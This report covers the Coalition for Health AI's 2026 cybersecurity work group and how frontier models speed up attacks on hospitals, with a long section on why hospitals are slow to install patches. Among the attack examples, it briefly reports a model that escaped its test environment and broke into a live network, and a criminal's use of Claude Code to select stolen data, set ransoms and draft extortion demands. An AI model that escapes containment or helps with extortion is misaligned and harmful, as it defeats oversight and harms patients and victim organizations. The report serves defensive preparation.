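# The Coalition for Health AI's work group on cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models

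## The coalition and the work group it formed

On August 12, 2026, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US nonprofit membership organization that writes voluntary guidance on AI in health care, announced a Health AI Cybersecurity Work Group of nearly 100 members. The group's task is to help hospitals, payers (the health insurers and public programs that pay for care) and health technology companies prepare for attackers who use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. It also wants to show these organizations how to use those models for defense. CHAI promised the results by the end of 2026, chiefly as playbooks, documents that tell staff which steps to take, and in what order, in a given situation, such as when ransomware has locked a hospital's patient records.

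CHAI tied the timing of the work group to Anthropic's Mythos models. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of what it calls its Mythos-class models. According to Healthcare Dive, Mythos can find vulnerabilities (flaws in software or its setup that an attacker could use) on its own and turn them into exploits (working methods of attack). The usual remedy for a vulnerability is a patch, a software change that removes it, but a hospital has no patch to install against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before a patch exists. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected firms so that they could repair their own software. Becker's Hospital Review's *8 health system leaders to craft frontier AI cybersecurity playbooks* dates the public release of Mythos-class models to June 9. In its press release, quoted in PYMNTS's *Coalition for Health AI Mounts Effort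 Against Cyberattacks* (2026), CHAI credits the models with "a fundamentally changed cybersecurity threat and defense landscape", a claim that needs evidence from actual attacks and tests.

The partners in Anthropic's early-access program, Project Glasswing, were mostly large technology and cybersecurity companies. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Sha Edathumparampil, chief digital and information officer of Baptist Health South Florida, observed that health care appeared to be missing from the partner list and asked AI developers to include hospitals and their software suppliers. OpenAI runs a comparable effort, Project Daybreak. In Digital Health Insights' *CHAI launches work group to write healthcare cybersecurity playbooks* (2026), CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said the work group began after both programs excited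 health care chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for their organizations' cybersecurity, who then pressed for an effort specific to their sector.

Randy Arvay, Duke Health's chief technology officer and CISO, who helps lead the work group, told Digital Health Insights that the top concerns are AI-enhanced attacks, identity security (control over who can log in as whom) and third-party risk. A bank's security chief might well give the same list. Hospitals differ mostly in what is at stake. They hold protected health information (PHI), the identifiable patient data that US privacy law covers and that thieves prize, and patients may die when their systems go down. The case for separate guidance is therefore strongest where a decision about computer systems also affects patient care, and weakest where the advice would be the same for any company with a network.

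### What CHAI was before the work group

CHAI started in March 2022 to identify where health AI needed standards and best practices. By April 2023, when it released its first large publication, the *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI*, its members included leaders from more than 150 organizations, among them Mayo Clinic, Johns Hopkins University, Stanford Medicine, Google and Microsoft. Health IT Analytics' *Coalition for Health AI Releases Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* gives that count and also lists federal observers from the Food and Drug Administration, the National Institutes of Health and two other offices. In December 2023 CHAI proposed a nationwide network of "assurance laboratories" for health AI.

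CHAI became more formally organized in March 2024, when it named Anderson its first chief executive (CHAI, 2024). Anderson, a physician and one of CHAI's founders, came from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government and had helped pay to set CHAI up. John Halamka, president of Mayo Clinic Platform, chaired the first board. The other voting directors were mostly data scientists and digital health specialists from organizations such as Duke, Stanford, Johns Hopkins and Microsoft, and two federal officials served as non-voting liaisons. The board was set up to think about clinical algorithms, and none of its directors held a security post, so CHAI had to find the expertise for its 2026 project elsewhere among its members.

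Membership has grown quickly. The March 2024 announcement put it at over 1,300 organizations, and Tarre (2026), in *Rubrik joins health AI coalition amid cyber resilience push*, reported nearly 3,000 in July 2026, including health systems, patient advocates, universities, start-ups, established technology suppliers and government participants. CHAI has also let individuals join since 2024, so any count of members that includes people will be higher. CHAI (2026) reported over 1,000 active work group members across all its initiatives in 2025, with 15 to 80 or more experts at each meeting. Its figure of nearly 100 members for the cybersecurity group is also a count of people, and the group is large by comparison.

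Almost everything CHAI had published before August 2026 concerned AI that a health organization chooses to use. The most substantial example is the set of governance playbooks that it released on May 27, 2026. More than 150 people from over 100 health care organizations took part in writing them, by the account of Pennic (2026), in *Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) Launches In-Depth Governance Playbooks*. The playbooks set out baseline controls under eight headings:

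- an AI policy
- organizational structure, meaning who answers for what
- resources
- management of an AI tool from first vetting to retirement
- risk and impact assessment
- data management
- oversight of outside suppliers
- education, training and feedback

They also lay the groundwork for a voluntary AI certification that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, was developing. Over the following weeks, CHAI added guides on narrower uses, including "ambient" AI (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes), agentic AI and matching patients to clinical trials.

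The cybersecurity project departs from this pattern because CISOs worry most about the AI that attackers use. A hospital can vet a supplier's diagnostic tool, ask for documentation and refuse to buy it, but it has no such control over AI that a criminal subscribes to. CHAI had a working group on privacy and security as early as 2024, but it worked on standards for health AI algorithms. The closest precedents in the May playbooks are the parts on risk assessment and outside suppliers, and even those concern tools that a hospital has chosen to consider.

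The governance playbooks are probably the best guide to what the new documents will look like. CHAI wrote them as baseline controls for each organization to interpret in its own circumstances, as 24x7 reported, and meant them to work in community clinics as well as large academic hospitals. Chandra Beasley, who directs IT at the South Carolina Primary Health Care Association, praised them for taking into account the shared services and limited capacity of community health centers. It is less clear whether many organizations use such documents. In March 2026 CHAI reported "220+" downloads of work group publications so far that year. That is a small number for a coalition with thousands of members, though it covers only about ten weeks, before the governance playbooks came out, and one download can serve a whole hospital.

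### Who is in the group

A leadership council of 14 people steers the work. Becker's Hospital Review names the eight who run security at health systems. Four work at university systems: Arvay at Duke Health, Janet Rathod at Johns Hopkins Health System, John Flores at the University of Texas Medical Branch and Shawn Kelly at UCI Health in California. Bruce James is CISO at Boston Children's Hospital. James Case and Kevin Hamel work at regional systems, Case at Baptist Health in Jacksonville, Florida (separate from Baptist Health South Florida) and Hamel at Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut. The eighth, Isaiah Nathaniel, works at Delaware Valley Community Health in Philadelphia, which has a far smaller budget than Duke Health or Johns Hopkins.

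Accounts of the other six seats differ a little. Healthcare Dive lists executives from health technology and cybersecurity companies, along with professionals from organizations that set standards or share information about cyber threats. The announcement, as reproduced in The NonProfit Times' *Clinicians Focus On Responsible Health AI*, also includes payer experts. Digital Health Insights lists academic medical centers, community hospitals, industry groups and technology companies. These descriptions are compatible, but the press coverage names only the eight hospital CISOs, so an outsider cannot tell which insurers or security companies are helping with the drafting.

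Two existing bodies are relevant to the work group whether or not they hold seats on it. Health organizations use the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Health-ISAC) to warn one another about threats, and it has its own working group on AI. The Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC) is the industry council that the US government recognizes as its partner on protecting the health sector. It published a guide to the risks of third-party AI in April 2026, four months before CHAI's announcement.

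Hospital CISOs in the group know which instructions a night shift can follow and which will go unused. Arvay's team at Duke is to help with the technical parts of the playbooks. Some participants have worked inside Project Glasswing or Project Daybreak. Anderson told Digital Health Insights that members from major health systems and cybersecurity companies may get early access to frontier models, which would let them write about attack and defense from experience.

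One drawback of this mix is that security companies help steer guidance that could influence what hospitals buy. Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, would like it to have that influence, and in the same interview imagined a future in which suppliers build their products for CISOs on these best practices. Arvay said that the goal is not to recommend huge expenditures. Readers will be able to check that in the finished playbooks by counting the steps that require a new purchase.

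Anderson said that content useful only to experts at leading academic centers and rich urban systems would be "a failure", and the group is trying to recruit CISOs from rural hospitals and regional community health centers. One of the council's eight CISOs comes from a community health center, and none comes from a rural hospital. The wider membership may be more mixed, but CHAI has not published the list.

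CHAI offers the public a newsletter and a kickoff webinar, but keeps the group's forum, discussions and shared resources in a portal for members. Its stated mission for the group is to help the sector adopt "concrete defensive and operational practices" that improve readiness "without adding unnecessary burden". The second part is hard because a security team with no spare hours will find almost any new practice a burden.

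### The promised documents

The two August reports list the same planned publications from the group. A longer September 8 article, which draws on interviews with Anderson and Arvay, lists a somewhat different set.

| Document | Healthcare Dive and Becker's Hospital Review, August | Digital Health Insights, September |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive playbook | Listed | Listed |
| Offensive playbook | Listed | Mentioned only as something Duke will help to write |
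| Risk assessment tool | Listed | No tool by that name; playbooks to help CISOs identify and reduce risk |
| Operational playbook for health system and payer CISOs | Absent | Listed |
| Policy briefs | Absent | Listed |

Only the defensive playbook is clearly identified. It covers where security leaders should concentrate their effort as attackers adopt the new models. The operational playbook, as Anderson described it, covers how CISOs can bring AI tools into their own security strategy. The September article lists "offensive and defensive playbooks" as well as an operational one, which suggests three separate documents. Still, the operational playbook could be the offensive one under a milder title, because "offensive" in security work commonly refers to penetration tests, and AI tools are well suited to those. Penetration tests are authorized simulated attacks that show which weaknesses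 an intruder could use.

The missing assessment tool is the more worrying gap, because it would let a hospital measure its own exposure and decide what to do first, which a playbook on reducing risk might not. The September article may simply have left the tool out, or the plan may have changed in the four weeks between the reports. CHAI's public page for the group does not settle this, since it describes the mission but names no documents. The August list is more likely to be the official one, because both outlets were reporting the announcement itself. Only the September article mentions the policy briefs.

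The timetable is tight by CHAI's standards. CHAI and the Joint Commission announced their partnership in June 2025, issued initial guidance that September, and produced the governance playbooks the following May, more than eleven months after the announcement. The cybersecurity group gave itself twenty weeks to produce two or three playbooks and a tool. Meeting every two weeks, it has time for about ten meetings, and the models it is writing about change between drafts.

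In early December 2026, none of these documents had appeared on CHAI's news page, where the only entry on the cybersecurity group was the August 12 announcement. In September, CHAI had called on its members to help build "trust infrastructure" for AI and agreed to become a steward of OVERT, an open standard for verifying AI safeguards. On October 1 it released an AI Intake Playbook with a set of common intake controls, which was the newest item on the page. The work group's documents may exist elsewhere, because CHAI has published some guides on its blog instead, including one on agentic AI in July, and the members' portal may hold drafts that outsiders cannot see. The deadline was still a few weeks away.

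## How frontier models speed up cyberattacks

CHAI says on its work group page that frontier models are compressing attack timelines "from days to minutes" and "industrializing" ransomware and the theft of protected health information, but it offers no measurements for either claim. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, said in the organization's *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber* that chief information security officers fear Mythos-class tools will cut the timeline from months or days to "hours and minutes".

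How much frontier models speed up a cyberattack depends on which part of the attack is timed. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's study of AI models as attackers, divides an intrusion into seven steps, from scouting the target to controlling its whole network. Four broader stages are enough to describe an attack on a hospital. The attacker finds a flaw, builds an exploit for it, moves from the first computer to the rest of the network, and then steals data or locks systems. An attacker with a stolen password can skip the first two stages.

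### Finding a flaw

Finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software used to take an expert and a lot of patience. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in April 2026, describes how the company's own model does this work. The researchers gave the model a program's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability, then left it to work alone. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely.

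The cost was modest. A thousand runs on OpenBSD came to less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is the fairer measure. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video program that security researchers had tested heavily for years, cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw.

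Outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's findings at the time, because fewer than 1% of the flaws had been patched and the company withheld details of the rest. But it paid outside experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases they gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model had. The security firm XBOW also ran its own tests. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

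XBOW also found that the model did much worse when it could only read code and had no running system to probe. Many flaws come from the way people set up a system or connect its parts. An attacker can buy or download a common program to practice on, but rarely has a copy of a particular hospital's network. At this stage, models therefore probably help attackers most against widely used software.

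### Building an exploit

A flaw is of little use to an attacker who cannot exploit it, and building the exploit is often harder than finding the flaw. Mythos Preview improved most at building exploits. Epoch AI, a research organization, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to check Anthropic's claims and judged the model a major advance in exploit development. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic's researchers, reached the same conclusion. The researchers were most worried that the model could combine several partial exploits into a complete attack, and this was one of their main reasons for restricting its release.

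Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to build exploits from flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced a working exploit 181 times. Mythos Preview also wrote some exploits in hours that professional penetration testers said would have taken them weeks.

The model also lowered the skill needed to produce an exploit. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious vulnerability one evening and had a complete, working exploit the next morning, without needing to understand the exploit themselves. A typical criminal would have a harder time, because these engineers worked for the company that built the model and faced none of its public restrictions.

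For hospitals, the results on flaws that already have a patch may matter more than the zero-days. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and every computer without the patch remains vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues gave the model 100 known flaws in Linux, an operating system that many servers run. It picked out 40 that looked usable and built working exploits for more than half of them. One exploit took half a day and cost less than $1,000. A hospital that needs weeks to install a patch would be exposed for nearly all of that time.

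The flaws the model exploited in that experiment were more than a year old, so its training data may have included discussions of them. The researchers doubt that this explains the result, because the model wrote equally complex exploits for previously unknown flaws.

After several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's several layers of protection kept it from turning any of them into a working remote attack. The researchers expect defenses that only make an attack tedious to lose much of their value, since tedium does not slow a model down. They expect defenses that block a route of attack completely to hold up better.

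### Moving through a network

An intruder who controls one computer still has to work out what else is on the network, collect passwords and gain wider permissions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures how well they can do this on simulated company networks. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to complete. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

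In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulation started after the attacker had gained access to the network. It had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

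Later models did better, and on harder tests.

| Simulation | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: company network with a planted way in | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: industrial control system | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
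| Zero Energy: better-secured company network, no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The last three results come from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1. All three models are OpenAI's. The institute spent five months building the Zero Energy test with the security firm SpecterOps and expected it to remain difficult for some time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to complete it, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

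Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack on a similar company. The institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. A setup error gave the models more initial access than planned, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network had automated security controls but no security team watching it. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could avoid detection or continue an attack after defenders responded.

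That last condition is more reassuring for some hospitals than for others. A large health system may have analysts on duty around the clock who can cut off an intruder, but a small hospital with nobody watching its network at night looks much more like the simulation.

Booz Allen ran a test on a network closer to a defended one, with intrusion-detection sensors. It scored each model on the actions verified in the network's logs, and only Claude Mythos went from first access to full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The models had no supporting software, and Booz Allen argues that testing them this way understates the risk because real attackers pair models with tools that make them more effective.

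### Stealing data and locking systems

There is much less test evidence on the final stage. "The Last Ones" ends when the attacker has taken over the network, so it does not measure how quickly a model could find a hospital's patient records and copy them out. Ransomware already encrypts files automatically, so a model would save little time there. It could save more on related tasks, such as sorting through stolen files and deciding how much ransom to demand.

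In August 2025, months before Mythos Preview existed, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, and to threaten to publish it. Claude helped choose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to set ransom amounts and drafted the demands.

The 2025 extortion case is the best support for the word "industrializing". Extortion on this scale would normally take a team, and the number of skilled people in a gang has always limited how many victims it can handle at once. If a run costs a few hundred dollars, a gang can handle more. Weiss's main fear for health care follows from this. He expects simultaneous outages at several hospitals to become more likely, which would leave patients across a region with nowhere nearby to go. The case shows that AI can help a single criminal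 rob many organizations, but one case does not establish that the theft of patient data has become an industry run by frontier models.

### Whether attacks now take minutes

The published measurements support "days to hours" better than CHAI's "days to minutes". Exploits that took experts weeks now take a model hours or half a day. The quickest complete attack on Zero Energy took more than five hours, even with a head start. Individual steps surely take minutes, and CHAI may have meant those, but it does not say what start and end points it used.

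The figure may soon become accurate. GPT-6.2 Astra cut the typical time on Zero Energy by almost two thirds from its predecessor's. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend.

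The difference between minutes and hours may matter little to a hospital, because an attack that lasts five hours can begin after the IT staff go home and finish before they come back.

### AI in attacks on real organizations

Simulations measure what a model can do when researchers direct it to attack a target. Real attacks provide less evidence, and that evidence is harder to interpret, partly because victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI.

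In the fall of 2025, Anthropic reported what Booz Allen describes as the first large-scale espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. Booz Allen also cites two cases from 2026. In July, in the Hugging Face incident, named after the AI company, a model under test discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into a live network. In August, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country. The Hugging Face incident is an alarming demonstration, but it was an accident during testing, so a hospital can learn little from it about what criminals are doing.

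Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, September 22, 2026). Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Martin also wrote that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

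On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and that organizations in multiple sectors had reported incidents. The attackers were using AI hacking software originally designed for authorized security testing. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. But the agency stressed in a blog post that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

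The NCSC also said that these attackers use "cheap, capable open models" or commercial ones bought through illegal resellers. This complicates CHAI's focus on frontier models, because attackers are already causing trouble with much weaker ones. A hospital that prepared only for Mythos-class zero-days would not be ready for these attacks.

When flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, became public in October 2026, many people feared mass attacks. None had been reported by October 26, but that was too soon to show that the danger had passed. On November 3, the NCSC said that, for software in general, vendors were finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities than before, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency's head, Richard Horne, nevertheless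 warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months.

The November reports are compatible. Attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses more often while making little use of newly discovered ones. Patches may also be keeping pace with the new weaknesses, at least at organizations that install them quickly.

Scott Dresen, chief information security officer of Corewell Health in Michigan, had predicted much of this. He told Becker's Hospital Review that models such as Mythos shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation and make sophisticated attacks easier for less skilled people, but bring no entirely new cyber risks. Corewell assumes that everyone will eventually have these capabilities, and it plans to prevent, withstand and recover from fast, automated attacks.

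British officials broadly agree with him. Horne said the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and use long-tolerated weaknesses at great scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

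The strongest evidence against Dresen's view is Zero Energy. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. The AI Security Institute called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its earlier simulations. The NCSC responded the same day with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Dresen's view fits the attacks that organizations have reported so far, but it may fit less well once criminals have models that can work out a new route into a network secured according to good practice. Even then, a hospital would face the familiar harms of stolen records and systems that are down, and much of the recovery would also be familiar.

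### How far the capability has spread

On May 12, 2026, Health-ISAC and Quest Diagnostics, a US laboratory company, published *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications*, which forecasts how soon attackers will get such models. They expected AI models that can find vulnerabilities and have no controls on their use to spread across the internet by mid-to-late 2026. They also expected Chinese firms to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027.

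The bulletin's cautionary example was Cobalt Strike, a legitimate program for penetration tests. Criminals have abused it since 2012, including against health care organizations. Health-ISAC, Microsoft and the program's owner, Fortra, did not make real progress against that abuse until 2023, according to TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*. The bulletin raised the concern that Mythos would be abused in the same way and cited early claims that unauthorized people had already gained access.

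Like Fortra's product, the AI hacking programs that the NCSC described in November began as tools for authorized testing. Fortra could pursue people who used unlicensed copies, and Anthropic can cut off a customer who misuses Claude. But nobody can do either with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters, modify them and run the model in private.

Anthropic's public release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9 did not fulfill the forecast. The model refuses many cybersecurity requests and passes them to a weaker model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). For most attackers, the date when an open-weight model of similar ability appeared is more relevant.

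In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2% on tests of cyberattack ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. The same month, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute cautioned that its findings did not show whether open models would soon make a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

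Price was already no obstacle. A full-length run on "The Last Ones" cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weakest of the three. Safeguards barely slowed the institute's testers, who asked again when DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task.

Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. The company said it had first cut hacking material from the model's training data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But on December 8, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Neither model completed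 the institute's hardest simulation.

The Health-ISAC forecast was right about the Chinese firms, at the early end of its range, and largely right about the spread. Attackers no longer need Anthropic's permission or a stolen account to use a model at the level that caused so much concern in the spring. The forecast could not establish how quickly criminals would start using such a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for only a few weeks by early December, and the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported began before the weights were released.

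The best closed models have meanwhile improved. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did to Zero Energy would appear between about March and June 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards it came with.

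## Why hospitals fall behind on security repairs

Anthropic's tests on Linux showed that once a patch is public, an attacker with a frontier model may need only half a day to build an exploit for the flaw it fixes. Hospitals take far longer to install the patch. Before a patch exists, someone has to find and report the flaw, and the vendor has to write the fix. The hospital then has to test the patch, agree on a time to take systems offline, and install it. Frontier models have made finding flaws much faster but have so far done less to speed up the other steps.

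### From a reported flaw to a patch

Researchers who find a flaw normally report it privately to the software's maker. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual convention, in which the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

Hospitals are often left out of this exchange. In October 2026, Google announced that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw that exposed sensitive data in hospital software used worldwide. The announcement did not name the vendor, according to *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026). Withholding the name keeps attackers away from the software until a patch is ready, but a chief information security officer could not tell from the news whether their hospital used the software.

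Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how much faster software flaws are being found than fixed. In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and whose maintainers are often volunteers. By May 22, it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of those flaws, or 6%. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded these figures on May 23. The 6% does not apply to the partners' 10,000 flaws.

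The May 22 count was bound to look bad because it was taken so early. A flaw that Anthropic reported on May 20 counted as unpatched however quickly the maintainers worked. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed a few patches. The company said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws that have already been patched, so it leaves out the slowest.

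In the newest count, from November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, or 12%. The share is low partly because new reports kept arriving, and each one lowered it before anyone had time to act. But timing does not explain everything. Even if all 629 known patches fixed flaws from the May batch, which was by then more than five months old, they would cover only about 39% of that batch. The true maximum may be a little higher, because Anthropic has since stopped counting some duplicate reports (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

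VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives harsher figures. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September, and compared them with all 37,966 findings from the models. The comparison is unfair because most of those findings were candidates that no person had yet checked, and maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them.

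Garrity's complaint that the work of checking has shifted to the maintainers is better supported. In October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had examined 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity.

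Hospitals buy most of their clinical software and cannot rewrite it, so they depend on a vendor, and sometimes a chain of vendors, to fix flaws. Companies that own their code can move much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning tool used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own software.

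Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website or device is genuine. wolfSSL's maintainers patched it, but if a medical device contains wolfSSL, its manufacturer still has to build the corrected version into an update and send it to hospitals. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers fix it, so its count would include this one even if no hospital had installed the update.

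Large commercial vendors, by contrast, now issue more fixes than their customers can easily absorb. Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 vulnerabilities in October 2026, according to *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026), and about 1,090 more in November, according to *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026). Microsoft bundles its fixes, so hospitals don't install each one separately, but an update that changes more of Windows gives them more to test.

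Attackers were exploiting only one of the November flaws when Microsoft released the fixes, but Childs warned against taking much comfort from that. He argued that AI is better at working backward from a patch to the flaw it fixes than at finding and exploiting bugs in software whose source code is secret.

### Testing, downtime and installation

*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) examines patching delays at an Australian state health agency and the American company it paid to patch its 1,500 servers. The researchers analysed a shared spreadsheet of patching tasks from October 2016 to May 2021 and observed 66 meetings.

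The agency allowed itself two days to learn of a patch and download it. It was supposed to decide which systems needed the patch by the end of the first week, test it by the end of the second and install it by the end of the fourth. A server could therefore remain exposed for almost a month even if the agency met every deadline.

Of 232 completed tasks, 132 ran late and 57 finished on time. The researchers excluded the rest, for example because they lacked an end date. These figures don't show that the agency installed most of its patches late, because a few hundred spreadsheet rows cannot cover every routine patch on 1,500 servers over more than four years, and staff had more reason to record the troublesome ones. The study is therefore better evidence of why patches are delayed than of how often.

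Installation accounted for 54% of the delays, and testing for another 15%. People waiting for one another caused more delays than technical problems did. Poor coordination was the most common cause, at about a quarter of those recorded, followed by teams or vendors who were late with information others needed.

The spreadsheet entries show that these problems were ordinary. One server's patching slot, from midnight to 3 a.m., clashed with its full backup. In May 2019 somebody proposed moving the slot to between 6 and 9 a.m., but five weeks later the managers who had to approve the change had not replied. A hospital banned changes to its systems from mid-November to early December, so the team had to move its patching to another date. Rearranging such schedules for custom dates took 15 to 20 hours a month. Another time, the team had completed only 72.9% of the planned installations by late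 morning and had to ask for two more slots.

Downtime is harder to arrange in a hospital than in most workplaces. Installing a patch usually means restarting the computer, and staff may be using that computer to look up a patient's allergies or read a scan. An office can restart its servers on a Sunday night, but an emergency department uses its systems around the clock. Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida told Becker's Hospital Review that electronic health records and other clinical software have longer upgrade cycles because clinical systems need to keep running.

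Testing is slow too, because hospital systems constantly exchange information, and a patch that breaks the link between the laboratory and the patient record can endanger patients just as an intruder can. Dissanayake and colleagues found that faulty patches added to the delay, since staff spent a long time looking for a mistake of their own before they realized that the vendor had made it. A hospital that skipped the tests to save two weeks would lower its risk of an attack but raise its risk of an outage, and it cannot easily tell which is more likely.

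In the spring, some hospital executives expected to have to change these habits. Brent Lamm, chief information officer of UNC Health in North Carolina, had begun warning clinical teams about maintenance at shorter notice than usual. Robert Eardley, his counterpart at University Hospitals in Cleveland, expected software changes every night. A team that meets every two weeks to plan monthly patches, as the Australian one did, could not work at that pace.

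### Systems with no patch to install

Nobody makes patches for some hospital systems anymore, so there is nothing to test. Hospitals keep an expensive scanner as long as it produces good images, which can be years after support for its operating system has ended. The hospital usually cannot replace the operating system on its own because the manufacturer has approved the machine to run only with particular versions.

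Dissanayake and colleagues found the same difficulty on ordinary servers. The agency could upgrade an old system, retire it or pay the vendor for extended support. All three options were costly, and the work was risky because most of the old systems ran critical medical services. Resolving these dependencies sometimes took several months.

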